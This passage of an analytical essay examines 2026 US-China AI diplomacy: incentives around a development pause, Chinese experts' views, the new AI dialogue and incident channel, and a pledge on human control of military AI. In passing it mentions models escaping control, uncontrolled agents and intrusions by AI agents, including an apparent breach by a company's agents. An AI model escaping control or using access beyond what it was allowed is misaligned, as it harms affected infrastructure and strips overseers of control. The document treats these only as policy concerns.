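A pause agreed by both countries would keep the gap between their models at seven months, but Chinese chipmaking would continue unless the agreement covered it. In the invented distributions used earlier, the chance that Chinese EUV production comes before the automated coder rose from 17% to 30% when the coder was delayed by three years. At that rate, a delay of one or two years would add four to nine percentage points. American officials who rely on their country's advantage in chips therefore have some reason to resist a pause even if China observes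 it.

Several Chinese experts rejected the idea of slowing AI development at a forum in Hong Kong, after Amodei and Altman had published further warnings on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred aviation-style safety standards with mandatory incident reporting. He didn't think powerful people with interests at stake should set the pace.

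Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the same forum that AI had already begun to improve itself, yet he also opposed a slowdown. He and the American letter-writers agree that AI research is being automated or soon will be, but they disagree about what to do. None of these experts speaks for the Chinese government, but their comments suggest that convincing Beijing the date is near would not be enough to win its support for a pause.

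### Two accounts of one agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first AI exchange in September, during trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the exchange. A few days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

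The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They otherwise match closely, though the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and the State Council "in November".

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump uses the term for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, so the name is not evidence of how soon he expects machines far better than humans.

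Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. The Arabic news site Arab48 noted that the White House did not say which agencies would run it or which events would count. The definition of an incident matters because each country might want to report different things. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu observes that a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash could all be incidents.

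### What had come of it by late November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Chinese plans were similar but focused more on reporting. 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the countries could aim to agree on what counts as a serious risk, how quickly to report a model that escapes control, and how to involve other countries. Neither side's topics included the speed of AI development.

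Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

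The Chinese foreign ministry's account was more general. It mentioned preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

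The two governments set the next formal exchange for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still proposing in the Chinese outlet Caixin that it cover what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the meeting produced anything. By late November, the known results were a planned channel without public rules and a military pledge. Bessent had announced the pledge without details, and the Chinese account did not mention it.

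### What opened the talks

Fear that AI milestones were near may have brought the American and Chinese governments together. The signatories of the July letter asked for international cooperation because the companies thought they might soon automate AI research, and two months later Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue. Officials could also have heard the same warnings privately before the letter appeared. They would not necessarily have mentioned a date in public, because admitting that they expected a decisive system soon might have frightened their rival.

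The timing makes it less likely that the letter led to the dialogue. Reuters first reported plans for the dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026), a week before the letter was published. Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May had already brought AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, in the view of Fudan University (2026).

Alternatively, incidents and ordinary summit diplomacy may explain the talks. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48. OpenAI's breach made the danger easy to grasp. Even if AGI were thirty years away, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that an accidental break-in to Chinese infrastructure by an American company's agents was not a deliberate attack.

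But OpenAI revealed the breach on the same day that Reuters reported the planned dialogue, so the public disclosure can't have started the planning, though officials may have known about the breach sooner. The disclosure more plausibly influenced what the two sides discussed.

The diplomatic calendar explains the rest fairly well, because Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and needed agreements to announce. In September they also agreed to speed up work on a memorandum on military crisis communication, and defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The military pledge also had a precedent in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

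I think diplomacy probably opened the talks and incidents shaped much of the agenda, while fear of near milestones played a smaller part. Kyle Chan told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the discussions. Chinese state media said instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both explanations are about who is ahead rather than when anyone will reach a milestone.

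The date and source of the first proposal would help settle the matter. A government's suggestion of an AI dialogue soon after a briefing on automated research would support the first reading, while a suggestion from trade negotiators assembling a list for the May summit would support the second. Internal papers could show whether officials discussed forecasts or only hacking and accidents.

The agenda for talks will give some evidence of governments' motives, even without leaks. Governments worried about accidents need to discuss definitions, contact points and deadlines for reporting. Governments that expected AI research to be automated soon would also have to discuss the pace of training, the compute it uses and ways to monitor it. If those subjects appeared after forecasts shortened but without a new accident, alarm about the forecast dates would be a more likely motive than worry about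 accidents.

A trade dispute would also test whether the AI talks are mainly a by-product of good relations. The truce that Trump and Xi extended in September expires in January, and China has threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule. If the talks do depend mainly on good relations, either government might drop them as easily as Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If both governments kept talking through a trade dispute, that would show they feared something about AI more than they wanted the leverage they could gain by suspending the talks.
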